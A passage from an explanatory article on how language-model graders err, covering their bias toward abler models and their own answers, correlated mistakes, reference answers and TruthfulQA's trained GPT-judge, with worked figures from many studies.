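| Qwen 2.5 72B (83.7%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (75.4%) | AQUA-RAT | 62.5% | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (73.9%) | Same model, other attempt | MATH | 49.5% | 206 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (75.4%) | Qwen 2.5 14B (82.5%) | AQUA-RAT | 42.3% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 27B (67.5%) | Qwen 2.5 14B (82.5%) | AQUA-RAT | 15.0% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B (37.5%) | Qwen 2.5 14B (93.5%) | GSM8K | 15.0% | 20 |

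Across the model pairs, the gap in accuracy between the two models accounted for more than 78% of the variation in a grader's success rate (r² above 0.78). Qwen 2.5 14B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B on all three problem sets, so the larger model was not always the more accurate one.

The lowest figures come from few cases, because a weak model is seldom right when a strong one is wrong. Twenty judgments probably cover only about ten problems, since the grader saw each pair in both orders. Some wrong verdicts may also come from the grader accepting or rejecting both solutions, rather than choosing the wrong one.

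The problems also differ between rows. When the weaker model is right and the abler one wrong, a good solver has failed the problem, so the grader may well fail it too. The grader may even have reached the same wrong answer; *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this kind of overlap. A strong model's mistakes can also be more coherent and so harder to catch. The grader's low success on these problems is therefore not enough to show that graders favour abler models. Zhou and colleagues' comparison on a shared set of problems is stronger evidence.

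### Do graders judge by style?

Stephan and colleagues suspected that more capable models write more convincingly and that graders respond to the writing. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of the four largest graders. Some classifiers used only the words in the two solutions. Others used only sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, which leave out the numbers and the argument. Both kinds correctly predicted roughly 70% to 75% of the verdicts.

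That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the graders called both solutions correct 50% to 55% of the time. A classifier that always predicted this verdict would be right about half the time, so the linguistic features added roughly 15 to 26 percentage points.

The result doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts, either. A model that reasons well tends to set out its steps clearly, so a classifier could predict a grader's verdicts from grammar alone even if the grader carefully checked every step. The text also reveals the kind of problem, and "both correct" is a good guess for an easy one. Each problem appeared in dozens of comparisons, so a classifier could have learned which verdicts each problem tends to get, unless the training and test sets had no problems in common.

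A better way to test whether wording alone can change a verdict is to change an answer's style and keep its content the same. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) did this with reading-comprehension questions, in cases where a grader compared its own wrong answer with another model's correct one. Replacing two words of the grader's own answer with synonyms made it choose the correct answer more often, although human raters considered the original and altered versions equally good.

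When Mahbub and Feng had the grader paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's style, the grader favoured its own wrong answer more than before. The two answers still reached different conclusions, and the grader tended to choose the one it agreed with. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting answers in another style reduced graders' preference for their own answers but did not remove it.

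Style explained even less in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tested graders on mathematics written by students. It rewrote 72 solutions that a grader had misjudged by at least two points, using a standard format but keeping the reasoning the same. The grader still misjudged 88.9% of them by that much. Graders do respond to style, but the 70% to 75% from the classifiers does not measure how much.

### When favouring the abler model is reasonable

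As with human evaluators, it is reasonable for a grader that cannot check a solution to trust the more accurate model. The accuracies that Stephan and colleagues measured on MATH show how strong this argument can be. Qwen 2.5 14B solved 64.5% of the problems and Gemma 2 2B solved 7.15%. Suppose that exactly one of them is right about a given problem and that their errors are independent. The odds in favour of Qwen are

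(0.645 × 0.9285) / (0.0715 × 0.355) ≈ 24 to 1.

Before reading either solution, a grader that knew these accuracies should be 96% sure that Qwen is right.

Suppose the grader checks the work, and its check points to the correct solution 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a check in Gemma's favour divides the odds for Qwen by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds are still about 6 to 1, so the grader should choose Qwen anyway. Always choosing Qwen makes it right in 96% of these cases, compared with 80% if it trusted its check, but also makes it wrong every time Gemma is right.

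The result changes when the models are closer in ability. For Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 2.5 14B, the same calculation gives starting odds of only 1.6 to 1 for the larger model, so a check that favours the smaller one should decide the verdict. A sensible grader would therefore produce much the same pattern that Stephan and colleagues found, in which the weaker model's correct solutions lose more often as the gap in ability widens.

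A more reliable grader has less reason to rely on the source. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that 60 grader designs averaged 96.5% accuracy on a set of question-answer pairs. If a check of the MATH solutions were that reliable, it would shift the odds by a factor of about 28, just enough to outweigh Qwen's 24-to-1 advantage.

The real graders did not know which model had written which solution, so they could infer ability only from the text. A model that writes like a strong mathematician could therefore gain trust that its accuracy doesn't justify. Using such verdicts to measure accuracy is also somewhat circular, because if the grader accepts a solution on the assumption that its author is usually right, the score partly repeats that assumption.

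### Good rankings, bad scores

When graders favour the more accurate model, that model is easier to identify. The large graders consistently chose more solutions from the more accurate model of a pair, and the graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs.

The same graders were much less useful for choosing between individual answers. When Llama 3.1 70B picked one of two solutions to each problem, its choices were on average only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the better model's solution. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the grader, the gain was 0.9 points. On average, the graders did no better than a majority vote among the two solutions and one that the grader wrote itself.

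This favouritism distorts scores most clearly when the two models are equally accurate on a set of problems. In an example with 100 problems, exactly one model is right on each, and each model is right 50 times. The grader reaches the right verdict 95% of the time when the model that is stronger overall is correct and 15% of the time when the weaker one is, which is close to the extremes in the table above. A solution counts as accepted if the grader calls it correct, whether or not it also accepts the other model's solution. The scores then depend on which wrong verdicts the grader gives.

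| Grader's verdict when it is wrong | Abler model's score | Weaker model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other solution is correct | 90% | 10% |
| Both are correct | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| Both are wrong | 47.5% | 7.5% |

Both models have a true accuracy of 50%, but the one that is better overall scores at least 40 points higher in each row. In the last row, the gap arises almost entirely because the judge rejects the weaker model's correct solutions, and neither score exceeds the true accuracy.

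Such a set could be a topic on which a strong model has no special advantage. Two models might also be equally accurate on a whole benchmark, yet a grader that uses style to judge ability might score the one with more polished solutions higher. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, two of the models Stephan and colleagues used, are a good pair for testing this. They solved 93.25% and 93.48% of the GSM8K problems, so a large gap between their graded scores would have little to do with accuracy.

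### When the grader is one of the contestants

Stephan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly only 14.5% of the time when it compared its own wrong MATH solutions with correct ones from Gemma 2 2B, one of the lowest success rates they report. It did about as badly when the wrong solutions came from Qwen 2.5 14B, so a preference for its own answers need not be the cause.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more strongly when grading. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

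Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to test whether models favour their own answers because those answers are right. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. On MATH500 problems where only one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was correct 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

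These figures are compatible because the second situation is rare. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 such comparisons and chooses its own answer in all of them. If it also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other five, about 96% of its choices in its own favour are still correct. Most of its self-preference is justified, even though it rarely rejects its own answer when that answer is wrong.

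Some of that stubbornness may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A question that a model got wrong is probably one it finds hard, so it might also choose wrong answers from other models. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted self-preference only as the extent to which the grader favored its own wrong answer more than the other model's. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

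On MATH500, nine of the eleven graders showed no statistically significant excess, although each result covers only 20 to 144 problems. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception. It gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary tests from the 2024 paper on self-recognition and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries.

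Self-preference, unlike general uncertainty, gives one model's score an advantage over the others. After the control, this advantage still grew with model size on the general-knowledge test MMLU. It rose from 3 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B, and the Llama models showed a similar trend. A large model that grades both itself and a smaller model on such questions could therefore give itself a higher score even when their true accuracy is the same.

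Reasoning before the verdict might help. Chen and colleagues found that it made graders less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that longer reasoning helped more. Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent when they applied their control, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

Newer models give mixed results on questions without an answer key. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked their own and one another's answers to 620 questions from doctors. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. Opus ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first, so most of that lead was not self-preference. Without verdicts from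 medical experts, the rankings cannot show whether a model overrated its own answers or the others underrated them.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 graders on answers that two outside models had scored as similar in quality. Eight graders favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no preference. Grader size had no consistent effect. Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own answers more than Llama 3.1 8B did, though the smaller model seldom made the same choice when the order of the answers changed.

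Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found practically no bias when Claude Opus 4.5 graded models from its own family on how well they behaved in difficult conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After adjusting for how each grader used the scale, Petrova and Burden put Claude's bias at 0.01 points. This comparison can reveal a grader's preference for its own family, but not a preference that all three graders share, such as one for polished answers.

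## When the grader's own answers serve as the key

If a grader answers the question itself and accepts only matching answers, a persuasive argument cannot sway it, but each of the grader's mistakes becomes a mistake in the answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that such a grader tends to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understate the accuracy of stronger ones.

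### Scoring by agreement

Kim and colleagues used models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Helm, run at Stanford, had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. On Helm, the team used the answers of each company's most accurate model as a key to rescore the other models. On Hugging Face, they did the same with the most accurate model of each base architecture. They measured true accuracy with the leaderboards' own keys.

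With this method, a model's graded score is the share of questions on which it gives the same answer as the grader. The two can agree by both being right or by making the same mistake, so

q = P(both right) + P(both wrong with the same answer).

The model's true accuracy p is P(both right) + P(model right, grader wrong). Subtracting it leaves the score inflation:

q − p = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(model right, grader wrong).

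A model gains credit for each mistake it shares with the grader and loses credit for each question that it gets right and the grader gets wrong. The table shows the effect for two hypothetical models and a grader that is 70% accurate. It assumes that when a model and the grader are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 90% |
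| Both right | 45% | 66% |
| Both wrong | 25% | 6% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 15% | 3.6% |
| Model right, grader wrong | 5% | 24% |
| Graded score | 60% | 69.6% |
| Score inflation | +10 points | −20.4 points |

The stronger model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to less than 10. A perfect model would score only 70%, the grader's own accuracy, while an exact copy of the grader would score 100%.

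Being weaker than the grader doesn't guarantee a model an inflated score. What matters is how it does on the questions that the grader gets wrong. Let r be the share of those questions that the model answers correctly, and s the chance that it repeats the grader's answer when both are wrong. Then

q − p = (grader's error rate) × [s(1 − r) − r],

which is positive only if r is below s/(1 + s). With s at 60%, that limit is 37.5%. The weaker model in the table gets 17% of the grader's missed questions right, and the stronger one 80%. If the two sets of mistakes were independent, the weaker model would get half of those questions right and score 44%, below its true accuracy. Weak models gain because the questions that defeat a good grader usually defeat them too.

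The formula also implies that a score can be too high or too low by at most the grader's error rate, which is 30 points here and would be 5 points for a grader that is 95% accurate.

### Why stronger models lose here and gain elsewhere

Zhou and colleagues' graders accepted more wrong answers from stronger models, which seems to contradict this result. But those graders read full solutions and accepted most of the correct ones, so stronger models gained credit for wrong answers while losing little credit for correct ones.

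A grader that only compares answers rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong. In the example above, its TPR falls from 90% for the weaker model to 73% for the stronger one. Its FPR rises a little, from 30% to 36%, because the stronger model's few mistakes fall on hard questions that the grader often gets wrong too. But FPR applies only to the 10% of the stronger model's answers that are wrong, so the drop in TPR matters far more.

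Applying the false positive rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for one weak and one strong model (32% and 83%), with an assumed TPR of 95%, shows the contrast:

| True accuracy | Score from matching answers | Score from reading solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 63.5% |
| 90% | 69.6% | 93.8% |

Many graders probably both read the argument and compare its conclusion with the answer they would have given. If a grader with these rates picked one method at random for each answer, it would understate the stronger model's accuracy if it used matching for more than about 16% of answers. It would overstate the weaker model's accuracy however often it used matching.

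### How often models make the same mistake

Grading by agreement inflates scores only when models share wrong answers, which they often do. On Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

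Some of the overlap in wrong answers has an obvious source. Two Llama models, one of them a vision model built on the other's text-only base, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

More accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In a regression on the Helm data that adjusted for whether models came from the same company, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 percentage points more often when both were wrong than two models of average accuracy did. The increase on Hugging Face was about 5 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues,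 2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, each compared with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models can choose the same one without having much else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Agreement still exceeded chance by roughly 14% of the largest possible excess. Their measure does not fully remove the effect of difficulty, since two models also count as failing together when the same questions are hard for both.

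Errors in the official key are another possible cause, especially among the most accurate models, because two models that both answer correctly will appear to share a mistake when the key is wrong.

Recent models also share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two responses on 400 items from the RewardBench benchmark. The models were 91–93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open models averaged 66% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.20. Two graders that are both wrong about an item must have picked the same response, so the correlation measures how much their failures fall on the same items. Adjusting for item difficulty, estimated from the open models' results, barely changed the frontier models' correlation.

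Choosing a grader from another company may therefore not help much if it is about as capable as the graded model. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. A panel of frontier graders would repeat many of the same mistakes.

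High accuracy limits the damage. A grader that is 92% accurate can distort a score by at most 8 points through matching. But the same three frontier models averaged only 71% on a set of safety comparisons, where matching could distort a score by up to 29 points. For some questions, no available model could supply a correct key. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions from a mixed set and on 6 of 200 harder ones.

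### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Two models with the same true accuracy can get very different scores if one shares more of the grader's mistakes. Take two models that are both right 60% of the time and a grader that is right 70% of the time. The model that resembles the grader is right together with it on 55% of questions and wrong together with it on 25%, and gives the same wrong answer in 80% of the latter cases. The other model is right together with the grader on 50% and wrong together with it on 20%, with the same answer in 40% of those cases. Their scores are

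similar model: 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 75%

dissimilar model: 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 58%.

The 17-point gap comes entirely from how much each model's answers overlap with the grader's. Matching penalises a model for being more accurate than the grader, but if two models are equally accurate, it gives a higher score to the one that agrees with the grader more often.

Kim and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in practice with a regression on how often each of 60,726 pairs of Hugging Face models gave the same answer. This agreement rate is also the score that either model would get with the other as grader. After adjusting for both models' accuracy, agreement was 6.0 points higher if the two had the same base architecture and 5.3 points higher if they came from the same company. On Helm, where the team had no data on architecture, a shared company added only 1.2 points.

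Size made a smaller difference. Agreement between two models rose by 1.8 points for each standard deviation by which they were closer in size, while a model's own size added about 0.3 points per standard deviation. By this estimate, a large grader gives the larger of two equally accurate models a slightly higher score because that model is closer to it in size, and a small grader would tend to score the smaller one higher.

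These figures come from comparing stored answers, whereas Goel and colleagues tested graders that read other models' answers. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that make sense without their answer options, and had 39 models answer each one in both multiple-choice and free-text form. Nine models then graded the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the grader.

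To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues adjust for the fact that two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their metric is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. On ten-option questions, two such models that are each right half the time would both be right on 25% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 3%, for a chance agreement of about 28%. If the pair being compared agrees on 50%, its similarity is (0.50 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or about 0.31. The full metric also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that rank different options slightly higher still count as similar.

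In one case, the grader's bias reversed the true order of two models. Qwen2.5-72B scored Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. Both scores look heavily inflated, but the exact amounts are unknown because accuracy on free-text answers could differ from multiple-choice accuracy.

With all nine graders, models more similar to the grader got higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since a weak model resembles a strong grader less. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three of the smaller graders, and it remained statistically significant for all nine. Similarity therefore explained 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained. Among the Qwen graders, scores followed accuracy about twice as closely with the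 72-billion-parameter model as with the 7-billion-parameter model, so more capable graders reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The results do not show that shared mistakes caused the higher scores. Models that choose the same options may also write in similar styles, and the graders read free text, so a preference for a familiar style could produce the same correlation. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

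A grader resembles itself more than any other model, and its preference for its own answers can badly distort rankings. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first among five models when it was the grader, but came last when the scores of five graders were averaged.

### Questions the grader cannot answer

Graders that read solutions also depend on their own answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models grade responses to questions they can and cannot answer themselves. The test set had 160 new business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. Six models answered all 200 questions, and finance analysts with access to written solutions labelled the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect.

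Five of the models then read pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and chose the more correct one. They did this with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a person. The table gives their agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Grader | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own | Could not answer: human |
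|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

For every grader, using its own answer as the reference improved its verdicts on questions it could answer and worsened them on questions it could not. The declines are small compared with the uncertainty (GPT-4o's was 0.14, plus or minus 0.17), but all five graders showed one. This split can't be seen in an overall figure when the grader can answer most of the questions. For example, GPT-4o's agreement across all pairs rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when it used its own answers.

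A wrong reference mainly makes a grader reject correct answers. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by editing the human references to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. The graders then accepted few wrong answers but rejected many right ones. References taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect, so the rejections were due to the wrong content and not just the lack of a useful reference. Occasionally, the graders identified a reference as wrong and overruled it.

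Such rejections can lower a model's score most when it can solve problems that the grader cannot, as in the matching example. Krumdick and colleagues did not report how the penalty varied with the ability of the graded model, so their experiment supports the mechanism but does not measure its effect on a strong model's score.

MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, has included wrong references of this kind. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the benchmark's mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 made a sign error, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, so a grader that relied on the reference would reject the right answer and accept 0 from any model that made the same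 mistake.

A grader with a correct reference no longer depends much on its own knowledge. With human references, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.80 even on questions they could not answer. When grading single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with its own references (0.63 against 0.52). On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own solutions worked about as well as human ones once people had confirmed them.

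This remedy suits questions with a single right answer. On short factual questions, Kumar and colleagues found that a reference raised a grader's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. When they gave a grader a human-written summary as the reference for judging other summaries, it wrongly flagged 85% of correct sentences, compared with 80% without one. This happened because a good summary can differ from the reference. Even for factual questions, references can omit correct answers. In 624 verdicts based on references, Feng and colleagues counted 66 that wrongly rejected an answer and 5 that wrongly accepted one.

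## The trained truth grader of TruthfulQA

A grader can also learn from human labels which answers are true. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained one, called GPT-judge, for their 2021 benchmark *TruthfulQA*, and compared its labels with human ones for 14 models of different sizes. GPT-judge had no planted errors, unlike the fruit grader, and its natural errors did not favour larger models. The larger models mostly scored lower, partly because of how the benchmark defines a truthful answer.

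### The questions and the human labels

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. Each invites a false answer that some people believe, for example that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods, because a model can learn them by imitating its training text. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

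Lin and colleagues graded the models' answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They gave every answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed score from 0 to 1, and counted answers scoring at least 0.5 as truthful. "I have no comment" scores 1, and so does "You smash a mirror" as an answer to what happens if you smash a mirror. Answering "No" to the question of why veins look blue scores 0.5, just enough to count as truthful, while a self-contradictory answer scores 0.49. They estimate that other people following their instructions would disagree with them on 2–6% of questions.

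### How closely GPT-judge matched people

GPT-judge is a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on about 22,400 answers labelled true or false. Lin and colleagues wrote about 6,900 of these as reference answers, and the models produced the rest. To test the grader on unfamiliar models, they trained a separate copy for each of the four model families, leaving out that family's answers. Every copy was still trained on all the questions, so the test does not show how GPT-judge would handle new questions.

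*TruthfulQA* reports 90–96% agreement with human labels on held-out models. That range fits the largest model in each family, but agreement was as low as 83.1% for the smaller ones. The agreement rate and the two truthfulness scores are enough to estimate GPT-judge's FPR. As a share of all answers,

accepted false answers = (disagreement + GPT-judge's score − human score) / 2.

Dividing this by the share of answers that people marked false gives the last column below.

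| Model | Truthful, human labels | Truthful, GPT-judge | Agreement | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 37.0% | 35.9% | 90.2% | 7% |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4% | 20.6% | 96.2% | 3% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6% | 45.8% | 83.1% | 17% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.8% | 27.5% | 93.5% | 5% |
| GPT-2 117M | 35.4% | 35.7% | 89.1% | 9% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29.3% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 7% |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 58.0% | 63.2% | 86.8% | 22% |
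| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 54.0% | 56.2% | 91.1% | 12% |

In every family (counting GPT-Neo and GPT-J as one), GPT-judge accepted a smaller share of false answers from the largest model than from the smallest, though the share did not fall steadily with size. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite with graders that had no reference answers. A likely reason is that GPT-judge was trained on the common misconceptions for every question. Larger models tended to repeat those misconceptions, while small models more often gave irrelevant answers that the references did not cover.

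GPT-judge ranked the models within each family in the same order as people did. Its errors would have mattered more if the models had been equally truthful. If the smallest and largest UnifiedQA models had both been truthful half the time, GPT-judge, with these error rates, would have rated the smallest truthful about 57.5% of the time and the largest about 53%.

Answer style affected GPT-judge's accuracy more than model size did. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 175B answer as a blog post, GPT-judge's agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 79.8%, and its estimated FPR rose from about 3% to 19%. It also agreed with only 89.5% of the labels on answers written by a person. Since 94% of those answers were truthful, a grader that accepted everything would have done better. GPT-judge wrongly rejected, for example, an answer stating that gravity does reach the International Space Station but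 astronauts there still feel weightless. Its training data contained few long or qualified answers. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a version of GPT-3 that can browse the web, used human graders because the model's answers were too unlike GPT-judge's training data.

### Why larger models scored lower

The human labels also show truthfulness falling with size, so GPT-judge's errors did not cause the trend. GPT-J 6B was truthful 17 percentage points less often than GPT-Neo 125M, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters (the paper says a sixtieth). Larger models learn their training text better, including its myths. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model repeated the question as a statement, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

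Lin and colleagues then changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies, rather than fortune cookies, come from. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these questions, which suggests that the original wording did not confuse the larger models for reasons unrelated to the misconception.

But much of the drop came from larger models giving fewer non-answers. The table splits each model's truthful answers into informative and uninformative ones.

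| Model | Truthful but uninformative | Truthful and informative | Truthful share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 22.8% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3 175B | 2.2% | 18.2% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 33.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-J 6B | 8.6% | 18.2% | 20% |
| GPT-2 117M | 23.0% | 12.4% | 18% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 8.5% | 20.8% | 23% |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 50.0% | 8.0% | 16% |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 34.9% | 19.1% | 30% |

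If only informative answers can count as truthful, the largest model in each family scores higher than the smallest. The largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models scored higher because they gave informative answers to more questions. Their informative answers were true about as often as those of the smallest models, and most were false.

Non-answers do not fully explain why GPT-J scored lower than the smaller GPT-Neo 125M. GPT-J was still 12% less truthful in a multiple-choice version, where models cannot decline to answer. However, no model did significantly better than chance on that version, so it provides little evidence about the models' knowledge.

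### How the definition changes a score

Because non-answers count as truthful, a model can raise its score by declining more often, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Lin and colleagues prompted GPT-3 175B to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The share of its answers that human labelers judged truthful rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share judged both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

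The definition of truthfulness can also decide which of two models scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. o4-mini leads by 2 points if only correct answers count, but GPT-5-thinking-mini leads 74% to 25% if declining also counts as truthful. However, counting only correct answers rewards models for guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

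The same effect can make a model look more truthful in a language it handles less well. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the benchmark translated into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Human graders judged that Llama 3 70B without instruction training was truthful on 36% of questions in English and 60% in Galician. But 98% of its English answers were informative, compared with 71% of its Galician ones.

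Techniques meant to improve truthfulness can also work mainly by making a model cautious. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's word choices by subtracting a weaker model's predictions. A stronger adjustment raised truthfulness from 84% to 93% but cut informativeness from 76% to 42%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%.

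### Newer models and replacement graders

Larger models now tend to score higher. Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters on English questions, and their best trained grader rated between 66% and 84% of each model's answers truthful. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that scores seem to improve with size even in models without further training, but leaves open whether this holds when models write their own answers.

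The update also introduced a two-choice version of the test, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to human performance. Multiple choice needs no grader, but *Gaming TruthfulQA* showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% of the old multiple-choice version's questions right without seeing them, using only patterns in the answer options. Language models do not seem to have relied on these patterns much, since nearly all of them did better on the new version.

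GPT-judge is no longer available because OpenAI had taken down the underlying model by February 2024. Ai2's *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B* is an open replacement, but its developers warn that it may not work with new prompts. Other researchers use general-purpose models. *TruthFlow* (2025), for example, gave GPT-4 the benchmark's correct and incorrect reference answers and had it label each response.

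Calvo Figueras and colleagues checked several trained graders against human labels on 100 questions answered by four newer models. In English, the Ai2 grader reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, and the best grader, based on Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.74. GPT-judge's figures for the original models convert to kappas of about 0.66 to 0.88, so both replacements' English scores fall within that range. In Basque, the Ai2 grader's kappa was only 0.20.

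In one comparison from the same study, the grader appears to favour the larger model. People rated the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B equally truthful in English, at 67% each, while the Gemma-based grader gave them 66.2% and 75.9%. But people graded 100 questions and the grader graded all 817, so the larger model may be more truthful on the full set. People also rated the larger model 7 to 14 points higher in three of the other four languages. The kappas combine all four models, so we cannot tell from them whether the grader was more lenient with the larger one.

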